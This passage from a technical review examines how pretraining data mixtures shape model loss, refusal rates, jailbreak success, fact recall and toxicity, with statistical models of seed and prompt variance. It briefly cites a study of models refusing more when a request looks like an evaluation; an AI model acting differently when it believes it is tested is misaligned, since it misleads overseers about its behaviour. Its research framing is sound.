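| HumanEval problems solved (%) | 19.5 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 15.9 |

A model trained on Python alone solved 16.5% of the problems, so the synthetic tasks seem to help in small amounts but not on their own. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the differences are small. The best mixture solved 37 problems, OpenCodeInstruct without synthetic tasks solved 32, and Python alone solved 27.

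Rubin's test of an automatic scheduler is more convincing. The scheduler, ADO, gives more training to the tasks whose loss it predicts will fall most. Within the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, it had cut OpenCodeInstruct to less than 5% of the variable part. The resulting models scored 2.4, 4.9 and 11.0 percentage points below models with matching fixed mixtures. In the worst case, the model solved 15 problems instead of 33. OpenCodeInstruct had an advantage because it was also the fine-tuning data, but real developers also fine-tune, and the scheduler could not account for this.

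### Regressions on released models

Instead of training a swarm, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, used 52 existing open models with published mixtures. They sorted the training data into eight domains and fitted this law separately for each of 11 benchmarks:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + (B/D^β) · Πₖ (wₖD)^(−γₖwₖ).

A positive γₖ means that text from domain *k* improves the benchmark faster than the average token does. For the harder tasks, the outcome is bits per byte of the correct answer, as in *Olmix*. On HumanEval, model size and token count alone explained 41% of the variation among held-out models, and adding the mixture raised this to 92%. A more complex version includes synergy, the extra gain when two domains such as code and mathematics occur together. This raised the median share of variation explained across benchmarks from 90.6%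 to 91.2%, so nearly all of the predictive power comes from the domains individually.

These data are observational, so the coefficients are hard to interpret, and Hamidieh and colleagues rightly describe them as associations. Developers who add more code may also filter their web text better or use a newer architecture, and the regression can wrongly attribute the effects of those changes to the code. Shares of different domains also tend to be correlated, and published descriptions of mixtures can be incomplete. The 52 models belong to only six groups, so there are far fewer independent recipes than models. The cross-validation held out individual models, so close relatives of a held-out model were probably still used to fit the regression. Thirty of the models come from DataDecide, a suite that varies the corpus under one training recipe, which reduces the confounding but does not remove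 it.

They also tested the predictions by training small models, at 30 million and 150 million parameters, on the mixtures with the best and worst predicted results for each of three benchmarks. The predicted best beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, most clearly on HumanEval (0.72 against 1.06 bits per byte at the larger size). Comparisons with an even mix of domains were less consistent. The even mix beat the predicted best on one benchmark at 30 million parameters, and lost to the predicted worst on another at 150 million. The regression seems able to tell very good mixtures from very bad ones, but it is less reliable for mixtures in between.

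Applying the same regression to the refusal rates of released assistants would be harder. Each developer does its own post-training, partly to change how often the model refuses, and separating the effect of the pretraining mixture from that of post-training would be very difficult.

### Attack success on four corpora

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring safety outcomes under a single training recipe. The paper introduces a corpus built mostly from openly licensed text. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from this corpus and from several others, without post-training. For four of the corpora, they report attack success rates, the share of prompts that led to output a classifier judged harmful. The benchmarks include AdvBench, which contains harmful requests; Do-Not-Answer, which contains questions that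 a responsible assistant should decline; and ToxiGen, which tests for hateful text about minority groups.

| Attack success (%) | AdvBench | Do-Not-Answer | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCorpus (English) | 70.6 | 21.6 | 12.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 85.8 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| MixtureVitae | 86.9 | 28.2 | 8.1 |
| Comma | 92.1 | 24.7 | 9.0 |

The 15-point gap between CommonCorpus and the next model on AdvBench is too large to be explained by the benchmark's choice of prompts. Some of the other gaps are tiny, such as the six prompts out of 520 that separate Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae on AdvBench. The ranking also changes with the test. CommonCorpus has the lowest rate on AdvBench and the highest on ToxiGen, while MixtureVitae has the lowest rate on ToxiGen and the highest on Do-Not-Answer. A single safety score for each corpus could not summarise these results, and a single number such as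 validation loss could not predict all three rankings.

Four corpora are far too few for a regression. They differ in many domains at once, so the results cannot show which domain caused a difference. Correlations would also mean little, because two random rankings of four items have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value a third of the time.

There was also apparently only one training run per corpus. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from several pretraining runs on each of many corpora, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both the corpus and the choice of pretraining run within a corpus substantially affected how often the jailbreaks worked. Runs that differ only in their seed normally end with very similar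 losses, so models with equal loss may refuse at different rates even when they were trained on the same data.

It is also doubtful whether the *MixtureVitae* results measure refusal. The classifiers judged whether the output was harmful, and a base model can avoid harmful output without refusing, for example by listing more requests or drifting off the subject. A weak model could therefore look safe. The CommonCorpus model may be an example, since it solved only 2% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 53% for the MixtureVitae model. But weakness cannot fully explain the results, because the Nemotron-CC-HQ model solved only 3% and still had an AdvBench rate of 86%.

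Base models can learn something like refusal if their training text demonstrates it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular safety reflections to pretraining and tested the models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model. For base models trained on ordinary corpora, though, "harmful output" is a safer term than "refusal".

### Comparing loss with safety outcomes directly

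No known study has correlated validation loss with refusal, honesty or toxicity across corpora. The closest evidence comes from models matched on performance instead of loss. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small corpus in which 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences significantly reduced the model's stereotype bias and slightly reduced its performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. The two models therefore differed in bias despite performing about equally well, so overall performance could not have predicted the difference.

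Earlier reports on large models are less informative because too much varied at once. *Llama 2*, the 2023 report on Meta's models of that name, noted an increase in toxicity in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter base models and suggested that a larger dataset or a different data mix might be responsible. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that a model trained on its filtered web corpus produced toxic text about as often as other popular base models, but was worse at recognising toxic comments.

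Much of the data for a direct test already exists. Chang and colleagues measured refusal in models trained on DataDecide's 25 corpora, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured stereotype bias in models from the same suite. Researchers could compare both outcomes with each model's validation loss without pretraining new models. With 25 corpora, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could detect a strong relationship but would easily miss a weak one.

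## Statistical theory: what changes when the outcome is a rate of behaviour

A refusal rate, unlike loss, is an average over perhaps a few hundred yes-or-no outcomes, each of which can depend on a single token. A regression that predicts loss well can therefore fail to predict the refusal rate, even if the mixture affects both. This section uses simple models with invented numbers to explain how this happens, then compares those numbers with published measurements to see how realistic they are.

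### The tokens that decide behaviour barely affect the loss

Whether a model refuses often depends on how its reply begins, for example with "Sorry" or "Sure". Suppose that one token in 100,000 of a held-out text is at such a point, and that the text always refuses there. One model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.1, and another gives it 0.9. Under greedy decoding, where a model always produces its most probable token, the second model would refuse and the first would probably comply. But their average losses differ by only

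ln(0.9/0.1) / 100,000 = 2.2 / 100,000 ≈ 0.00002 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss in natural logarithms.

Loss varies between seeds by much more than the difference between the complying model and the refusing one. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0027, and up to three times that with other training settings. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of the same corpus and found standard deviations of 0.0002 to 0.0032. Even the smallest of these figures, 0.0002, is about ten times the difference between the two models. With a standard deviation of 0.0027, detecting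 that difference reliably would take more than 200,000 training runs of each model.

The result depends on the invented frequency. If one token in 1,000 determined whether the model refused or complied, the losses would differ by 0.002, which is close to one standard deviation between seeds. That frequency is implausible for web text but could be realistic for held-out chat transcripts.

Loss could still predict refusal if the same domain affects both. For example, adding safety discussions might make a model refuse more and also raise its loss on code. But the two would be related only through the safety discussions, so the relationship could disappear in a swarm that varied other domains. Researchers would have to measure the relationship for each kind of mixture.

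### Thresholds between the mixture and the rate

Suppose that each prompt has a score, the log-odds that the model refuses it: ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of refusal. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses every prompt with a score above zero. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and that their mean, μ, rises in a straight line with the weight of one domain. The refusal rate is then the share of the distribution above zero:

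r = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows five invented mixtures, with the domain's weight rising in equal steps.

| Mean score, μ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, greedy decoding (%) | 2 | 16 | 50 | 84 | 98 |
| Straight line through the first two rates (%) | 2 | 16 | 30 | 43 | 57 |
| Straight line in log-odds through the first two rates (%) | 2 | 16 | 60 | 93 | 99 |
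| Refusal rate, sampling at temperature one (%) | 16 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 84 |

Each step in the mixture changes the mean score by the same amount, but the first step adds 14 points to the refusal rate and the second adds 34. A developer who tested only the first two mixtures and drew a straight line through their refusal rates would predict 30% for the third, but the true rate is 50%.

A link function converts the rate to a scale on which effects are closer to additive. The probit link, Φ⁻¹(r), recovers the mean score exactly here because the example uses a normal distribution. The more common logistic link, or logit, uses the log-odds of the rate, ln(r/(1 − r)). A straight line in log-odds through the first two rates predicts 60% for the third mixture, which halves the error. Both links keep every prediction between 0% and 100%. They give similar results between about 10% and 90% but differ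 in the tails, so the choice matters most when extrapolating from very low rates.

Neither link can recover information that the test did not record. A model with a mean score of −4 refuses 0.003% of prompts, and one with a mean score of −3 refuses 0.13%. On a test of 400 prompts, both models would most likely refuse nothing, so the developer would conclude that the domain has no effect. Raising the mean score by two more points, to −1, would take the rate to 16%. An abrupt rise in a rate is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change in the model itself.

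The same thing happens near 100%. If post-training raised every score by four, all five mixtures would produce refusal rates between 98% and 100%, and a large effect of the mixture would look negligible.

The choice of prompts also affects the shape of the curve. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 rather than 1, moving the mean from −0.5 to 0.5 would raise the refusal rate from 1% to 99%, instead of from 31% to 69%. A benchmark of very similar prompts therefore makes a model's behaviour seem to switch suddenly. If half the prompts scored four points lower than the rest, the rate would rise to about 50%, level off, and then rise again.

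Real prompts do seem to form groups like this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, varying the seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of a model's 20 replies received the same label (refusal, partial help or compliance). Of the requests involving copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. In terms of scores, the copyright prompts are close to the threshold and the self-harm prompts are far from it.

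Sampling makes the threshold less sharp. At temperature one, a model picks each word with the probability it assigns to that word, so a prompt with a score of −1 produces a refusal 27% of the time instead of never. The last row of the table gives the refusal rates averaged over prompts. A straight line through the first two rates in that row misses the third by only about five percentage points.

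This probably overstates the benefit, because real scores seem more spread out. In the invented example, with a refusal rate of 84%, about half the prompts would receive both refusals and compliant replies within five samples. Larsen found that 13–24% of prompts changed label between five samples at temperature one, in models with roughly similar refusal rates. Even under greedy decoding, 5–12% changed, because processors round numbers slightly differently and the judge model labels inconsistently. Most prompts are evidently far enough from the threshold that sampling rarely changes the outcome.

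Measuring each prompt's probability directly is another way to avoid the threshold. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a single output either shows a behaviour or does not, whereas the probability that a prompt elicits it is continuous. Many of their prompts had probabilities between zero and 1%, which an ordinary test would usually record as zero. They converted the probabilities to the scale −ln(−ln p) and extrapolated the highest values in a straight line from small sets of prompts to much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This supports extrapolating on transformed scales, but the models were fixed, and the effect of changing the mixture could be harder to predict.

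### Prompt sampling error and seed variance

A measured rate has at least two sources of random error. Another sample of prompts would give a slightly different rate for the same model, and another training run on the same mixture would give a slightly different model. For one run tested on *n* prompts with *k* replies to each, the variance of the measured rate is

Var(r̂) = V_seed + V_prompt/n + V_reply/(nk).

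V_seed is the variance between training runs, V_prompt reflects how much refusal probabilities differ between prompts, and V_reply reflects how much replies to the same prompt differ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the split between prompts and replies from the law of total variance. With one reply per prompt, these two parts sum to r(1 − r), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Repeated replies are therefore less valuable than new prompts, and a standard error calculated as if twenty replies to each of 400 prompts were 8,000 independent observations will be too small.

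Wang recommends testing both models on the same prompts, which cancels much of the error from differences in prompt difficulty. For example, HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when the comparison ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many attempts lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

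These methods do not reduce V_seed. Suppose two mixtures have refusal rates of about 16%, the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, and each training run gets a fresh sample of 400 prompts. The prompts contribute a variance of 0.16 × 0.84 / 400, or 3.4 in squared percentage points, and the seeds contribute 4² = 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs per mixture has to be

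2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (16 + 3.4) / 5² ≈ 12.2,

which means 13 runs. With 4,000 prompts it would be 11, and an unlimited number of prompts would not reduce it further.

Power calculations for benchmarks usually consider only the test items. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a normal approximation for two proportions to calculate how many items a comparison needs. For rates of 16% and 21%, this approximation gives about 940 prompts per model. But with a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, a test based on those prompts alone would find a significant difference between two models trained on the *same* mixture more than half the time. The difference would be real, but the developer would be wrong to attribute it to the data.

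### Measured seed variance

The best evidence on whether a standard deviation of 4 points is realistic comes from Chang and colleagues, who trained 150 one-billion-parameter assistants from DataDecide's 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds per recipe and two post-training seeds per pretrained model. They measured the share of jailbreak prompts that each model did not refuse. Individual models' rates varied around their recipe's average with a standard deviation of 3.44 points.

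Other studies varied only the seeds of later training stages. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) used three seeds to measure how much refusal one-billion-parameter models lost during preference training or reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions with five seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of several safety-training recipes for an eight-billion-parameter model.

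| Study | Seeds varied | Outcome | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training | Jailbreak prompts not refused | Standard deviation 3.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | Post-training | Refusal lost in preference training | Standard deviation 0.1–1.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Post-training | Refusal lost in reinforcement learning | Standard deviation 2.8–3.3 |
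| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Unsafe requests fulfilled | Range of 9 in the most extreme case |
| *Safety for Whom?* | Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Difference of up to 8.0 |
| *Safety for Whom?* | Safety training | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Difference of up to 2.3 |

Four points is therefore a reasonable but slightly pessimistic figure. The ranges and differences in the lower rows are the largest of several comparisons, so typical values are smaller. The spread also depends on the outcome. In *Safety for Whom?*, the rate of needless refusals varied much more between seeds than the rate of unsafe replies. No known study has measured seed variance in honesty or self-description, so a power calculation for either outcome would have to use a figure measured for refusal.

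When predicting behaviour from data, the size of seed variance relative to the differences between mixtures matters more than its absolute size. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in non-refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12–70% for the recipe. The recipes' average rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the error from measuring a single model. As a result, comparing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes wrongly 23.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

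Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points. This raises the chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two recipes from about 18% to about 43%. An 80% chance would take eight runs per recipe, even with enough prompts to make their sampling error negligible. Repeating only the post-training would average out only the smaller of the two sources of seed variance, though it would take much less compute. On the researchers' hardware, a post-training run took about 30 GPU-hours and a pretraining run about 745.

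Using the same seed for every mixture probably would not help much either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed and gave every copy the same post-training. They then compared how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. Models from the repeated runs correlated at 0.844, hardly more than the 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds. Models that shared a single pretraining run correlated at 0.985. Tiny differences in how processors add numbers were apparently enough to produce a substantially different model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the initialisation or only the data order likewise produced nearly as much variation in loss as changing both.

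For capability benchmarks, the last few checkpoints of a single training run may be enough to estimate this noise, which would take less compute than training many models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order). Nobody seems to have tested this for refusal, which would require post-training each checkpoint separately.

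Seed variance can also differ between mixtures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators with five seeds on data containing either 0% or 1.21% unsafe images, and measured how often the generators produced unsafe images. The standard deviation across seeds, which includes noise from generating the images, was 2.68 points for the clean data and 0.65 points for the data with unsafe images. If language models behave similarly, an estimate of seed variance from one mixture could be badly wrong for another.

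### A regression for rates of behaviour

A suitable regression can represent thresholds and both kinds of noise. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend modelling yes-or-no outcomes with a binomial distribution and a logistic link, with separate terms for the levels at which results vary. Applied to mixtures, this gives

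yᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(k, pᵢⱼ)

logit(pᵢⱼ) = α + Σₘ βₘwⱼₘ + aᵢ + bⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is the number of refusals among *k* replies to prompt *i* by the model from run *j*, wⱼₘ is the weight of domain *m* in that run's mixture, and βₘ describes the domain's effect. The terms aᵢ and bⱼ are random effects, which means the regression treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. A prompt that models tend to refuse has a high aᵢ, and a run that happens to produce a model that refuses often has a high bⱼ.

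Researchers have already fitted most of this model to refusals. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a binomial outcome, a logistic link and a random effect for each prompt to test whether models refuse more when a request looks like part of an evaluation. One of its estimates is 0.67 in log-odds, which would raise a refusal rate from 50% to 66%, or from 16% to 27%. To apply the method to mixtures, researchers would need to add the mixture weights and the run effect.

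Putting the run effect on the log-odds scale also lets seed variance change with the rate. A standard deviation of 4 points at a refusal rate of 16% corresponds to 0.30 in log-odds. The same 0.30 corresponds to about 7 points at a rate of 50%, but only 0.6 points at 2%. This would not explain the differences in seed variance among the image generators in *No Safe Dose*, because their average rates were too similar, so the spread of bⱼ may also have to depend on the mixture.

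When there are several replies per prompt, it would help to add a term for each combination of prompt and run. Chang and colleagues found that seeds affect which prompts a model refuses as well as how many, and a single effect per run cannot represent this. To predict an overall rate, the developer should average the predicted probabilities over prompts and runs. Using the probability for the average prompt instead would give the wrong answer. In the earlier example with a mean score of −2 and temperature one, the average prompt has a 12% chance of refusal, but the average rate is 16%.

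#### Why the coefficients need a reference

The data cannot determine α and all the β coefficients separately, because the weights sum to one, so adding 1 to every βₘ and subtracting 1 from α leaves every prediction unchanged. Chen and colleagues could drop a factor from the exponential law for the same reason. To make the coefficients identifiable, analysts usually set one domain's coefficient to zero. Each of the other coefficients then describes the effect of replacing data from that reference domain with data from its own domain.

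Suppose the coefficients are 0 for web text (the reference), 1 for code and 8 for safety discussions. Moving five percentage points of the mixture from web text to safety discussions raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.05 × 8 = 0.40, which would raise a refusal rate of 16% to about 22%. Taking the five points from code instead raises the log-odds by 0.05 × (8 − 1) = 0.35. If code were the reference, the coefficients would be −1 for web text, 0 for code and 7 for safety discussions, and the predictions would be identical.

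#### How many runs the regression needs

The regression pools information from every run in a swarm, so the swarm does not need 13 runs of each mixture. Suppose that a domain's weight has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the swarm and is unrelated to the other effects in the regression, and that the noise in each measured rate is 4.4 points, as in the power calculation. Detecting an effect of 2 points for every 10-point increase in the domain's weight would then take about 38 runs, and an effect of 1 point would take about 152. In practice, more runs would be needed because the domains' weights are correlated and the regression has to estimate many coefficients. New mixtures are generally more useful than repeated ones, but some repeats are necessary to separate seed variance from errors in the formula.

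A regression also avoids a problem with pairwise comparisons. With 25 data recipes there are 300 pairs, so testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms if no recipe had any effect. *evalci* corrects for this, but the correction makes real differences harder to detect.

A model whose log-odds are linear in the mixture weights is only a starting point, because the first few per cent of safety text might have a much larger effect than the next few, and two domains might interact. Comparing several formulas on held-out mixtures would show whether more complex ones predict better. All runs of a mixture, whatever their seed, have to be held out together, because otherwise the regression would be tested on mixtures it was fitted to.

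#### What the regression has to beat

The simplest baseline predicts the average rate of the training mixtures for every new mixture. For the models of Chang and colleagues, this baseline would typically miss a recipe's true average by about 3.5 points. A regression with an error of 3 points might therefore sound accurate but be hardly better than the baseline.

Noise also limits the measured accuracy of any method. Even a regression that predicted every recipe's average exactly would typically miss the rates of single models by 3.44 points and explain only about half of the variance between them. Testing against the average of three runs per recipe would raise the maximum share of variance explained to about three quarters. Researchers should therefore estimate this maximum before concluding from a low R² that the mixture has little effect.

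The second baseline uses validation loss alone, replacing the mixture weights with a single term:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = α + γLⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ,

where Lⱼ is the loss of the model from run *j*. The tiny contribution of the deciding tokens does not guarantee that this baseline will fail. Models with lower loss may, for example, learn more from the same safety training. If the mixture weights predict refusal no better than loss does, the regression may only be detecting which mixtures produce more capable models. In that case, a developer could use an ordinary data mixing law to predict the loss, and then predict refusal from the loss.

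## Pretraining sweeps that vary the share of one source

A regression that is linear in the mixture weights assumes that the tenth percentage point of a source has the same effect as the first. Researchers can check this with a sweep, in which they train several models with different shares of one source and plot an outcome against that share. The shape of the curve determines which regression would fit and how many shares, or doses, a developer would have to test. The most informative sweeps so far concern recall of facts and toxic language, and their curves differ greatly in shape.

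### A threshold in recall

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) mixes invented biographies with web pages from FineWeb-Edu. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random, so a model can only learn them by memorising them. The order and wording of the sentences change each time a biography appears. The paper tests recall by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepting only an exact match.

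The table shows results for 70-million-parameter models trained for 32 billion tokens on mixtures containing 320,000 biographies. Each figure comes from three seeds.

| Biographies (% of training tokens) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled (%) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 27.5 | 40.4 | 58.1 |
| Standard deviation between seeds (points) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

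Random guessing would score 0.44%, so the models recalled nothing at shares up to 20%, although even at 10% each biography appeared about 100 times during training. Models with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies to learn, scored near zero at shares up to 30% and reached a score of 80% at a share of 40%.

Training for longer barely helped. Gu and colleagues extended a 70-million-parameter model's training run to 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the mixture. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times but still recalled almost none of them.

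The jump also appears in validation loss on the biographies, which is continuous. The previous section's point that a smooth change inside a model can look abrupt when the outcome is a rate therefore cannot fully explain it. A regression on loss would have had the same difficulty as a regression on recall. The exponential law of Ye and colleagues, for example, cannot produce a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop.

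### The capacity argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by assuming that a fully trained model can store a fixed number of bits, *M*, about its training data. Training then resembles solving a knapsack problem, with each bit of capacity going where it lowers the total loss most.

Every biography is equally common, so every bit used on biographies lowers the loss by the same amount. If each fact comes up with frequency *p* within the biographies, one bit lowers the loss on biographies by *p*. Biographies make up a share *r* of the training tokens, so one bit lowers the total loss by *rp*.

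Web text is different because its patterns range from very common to very rare. The first bits store the common ones and are extremely valuable, while later bits are worth less and less. If the loss on web text is C + A/M^α, as scaling laws suggest, then the last bit of capacity lowers it by αA/M^(α+1), and lowers the total loss by (1 − r) times that amount. Biographies only receive capacity when a bit is worth more there than it is on web text:

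r/(1 − r) > αA / (p · M^(α+1)).

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a bit of capacity used for biographies lowers their loss by 10, and that the last bit used for web text lowers its loss by 4. If biographies make up 20% of the mixture, the bit lowers the overall loss by 0.2 × 10 = 2 when used for biographies and by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 when used for web text, so all the capacity goes to web text. At 30%, the reductions are 3 and 2.8, and the model starts to store biographies. The two are equal at the threshold of 28.6%. Longer training does not change the threshold, because below it web text remains the better use of capacity however often the biographies repeat.

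In Dai and Zheng's theory of mixing laws, domains also compete for capacity, but the theory predicts smooth curves because each domain contains skills of every frequency. As a domain's share rises, its skills cross their thresholds one after another, whereas the biographies all cross together. Gu and colleagues likewise expect the threshold effect to be less visible in a varied source such as Wikipedia.

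#### Predicting where the threshold lies

The argument also implies that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact, as a fraction of all training data, should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size. The researchers estimated α at 0.283 from the loss of different-sized models on web text, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. To test this, they trained models on 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, some much more common than others, and found the frequency at which each model's recall dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts that are 14 times rarer by the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer by the predicted one.

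This agreement is good enough that a developer could measure the threshold in several small models and extrapolate to a large one. Without this extrapolation, a swarm of small proxy models could show no benefit from a source that the large model would learn from.

The threshold also depends on how many different facts the source contains. With biographies at 20% of the tokens, a 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of the facts when there were 1.28 million biographies. Reducing the set to 800,000 at the same total share gave 1.2% recall, and reducing it to 720,000 gave 39.8%, because each biography appeared more often. In the theory, the odds r/(1 − r) at the threshold, where r is the biographies' share of the tokens, are proportional to the number of biographies. These results therefore imply a threshold of 29–31% for the full set, which is consistent with the earlier sweep, where recall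 was near zero at 30% and 80% at 40%.

The subsampling result is a problem for regressions on mixture weights, because recall was either almost nothing or about 40% even though the biographies had a weight of 20% in every case. A regression would also need to include how often the contents of a domain repeat.

### Toxic text: filtering it out and adding it in

Toxicity is closer to a propensity than recall is, since it concerns what a model tends to write. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large study of how pretraining data affects it, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, in which they trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. They scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier for insults, threats, profanity and similar language, and removed those above a threshold. They measured how often each model produced toxic text and, after fine-tuning, how well it recognised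 toxic text written by others. The table gives the average change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Share of C4 removed (%) | 2 | 5 | 14 | 24 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in toxic generation (%) | 0 | −9 | −24 | −35 | −52 |
| Change in toxicity recognition (%) | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −5.2 |

Filtering out toxic text lowered both the model's toxic generation and its ability to recognize toxicity, but by very different amounts. Removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 raised toxic generation by 16% and recognition by 1.4%. Developers of chatbots and developers of content moderation tools could therefore want different mixtures.

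Removing books, about 7% of the Pile, lowered toxic generation by 6%, while removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the Pile, raised it by 4%. Removing either the lowest-quality or the highest-quality documents from C4 also raised toxic generation. Some of these smaller differences could be seed variance, but they suggest that toxic generation depends on more than the toxicity of the removed text.

#### A sweep from 0% to 25%

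In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead and examined the models after detoxification. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds at each step.

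Before any detoxification, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan data, up to a share of 20%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average toxicity of continuations to ToxiGen prompts was 41.4 for the model trained without 4chan data and 49.5 for the model trained with 10%. The models also got steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share rose. Their average score on eight benchmarks of general capability stayed at 51–52%.

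The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table includes two of them, supervised fine-tuning and a common form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO). It also shows exam accuracy for base models trained on equal numbers of tokens.

| 4chan (% of training data) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy, base model (%) | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 31.4 |
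| ToxiGen toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 38.2 | – |
| ToxiGen toxicity after DPO | 38.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.3 | – |

DPO reversed the models' toxicity ranking. It lowered toxicity by 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the model with 10% 4chan data, which ended up much less toxic. Toxicity after DPO was lowest at a share of about 15% and rose again beyond that. The supervised fine-tuning curve has a similar shape but spans less than two points, so it could easily be noise. Anyone following a regression fitted to base models would have removed all the 4chan data, which was the worst choice for a model that would later go through DPO.

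#### Why the best share is not zero

Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on how models represent concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

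where vᵢ is the concept's direction, with length one. If toxicity is highly entangled with, say, discussion of religion, then suppressing one damages the other.

One test of the idea used tiny transformers with four dimensions and 12 patterns to represent. A group of patterns was highly entangled when it was rare in training, and less so as it became more common. In the one-billion-parameter models, simple classifiers trained to detect toxicity from the activations were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the clean one, and they were especially accurate on a few parts of the model.

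This would explain why some toxic data helps. Toxicity probably rises later because the base model keeps getting more toxic as toxic data is added, while the benefit of a clearer representation levels off. But the evidence for the mechanism is indirect, since an improvement of one percentage point is small compared with a 20-point difference in how much toxicity DPO removed.

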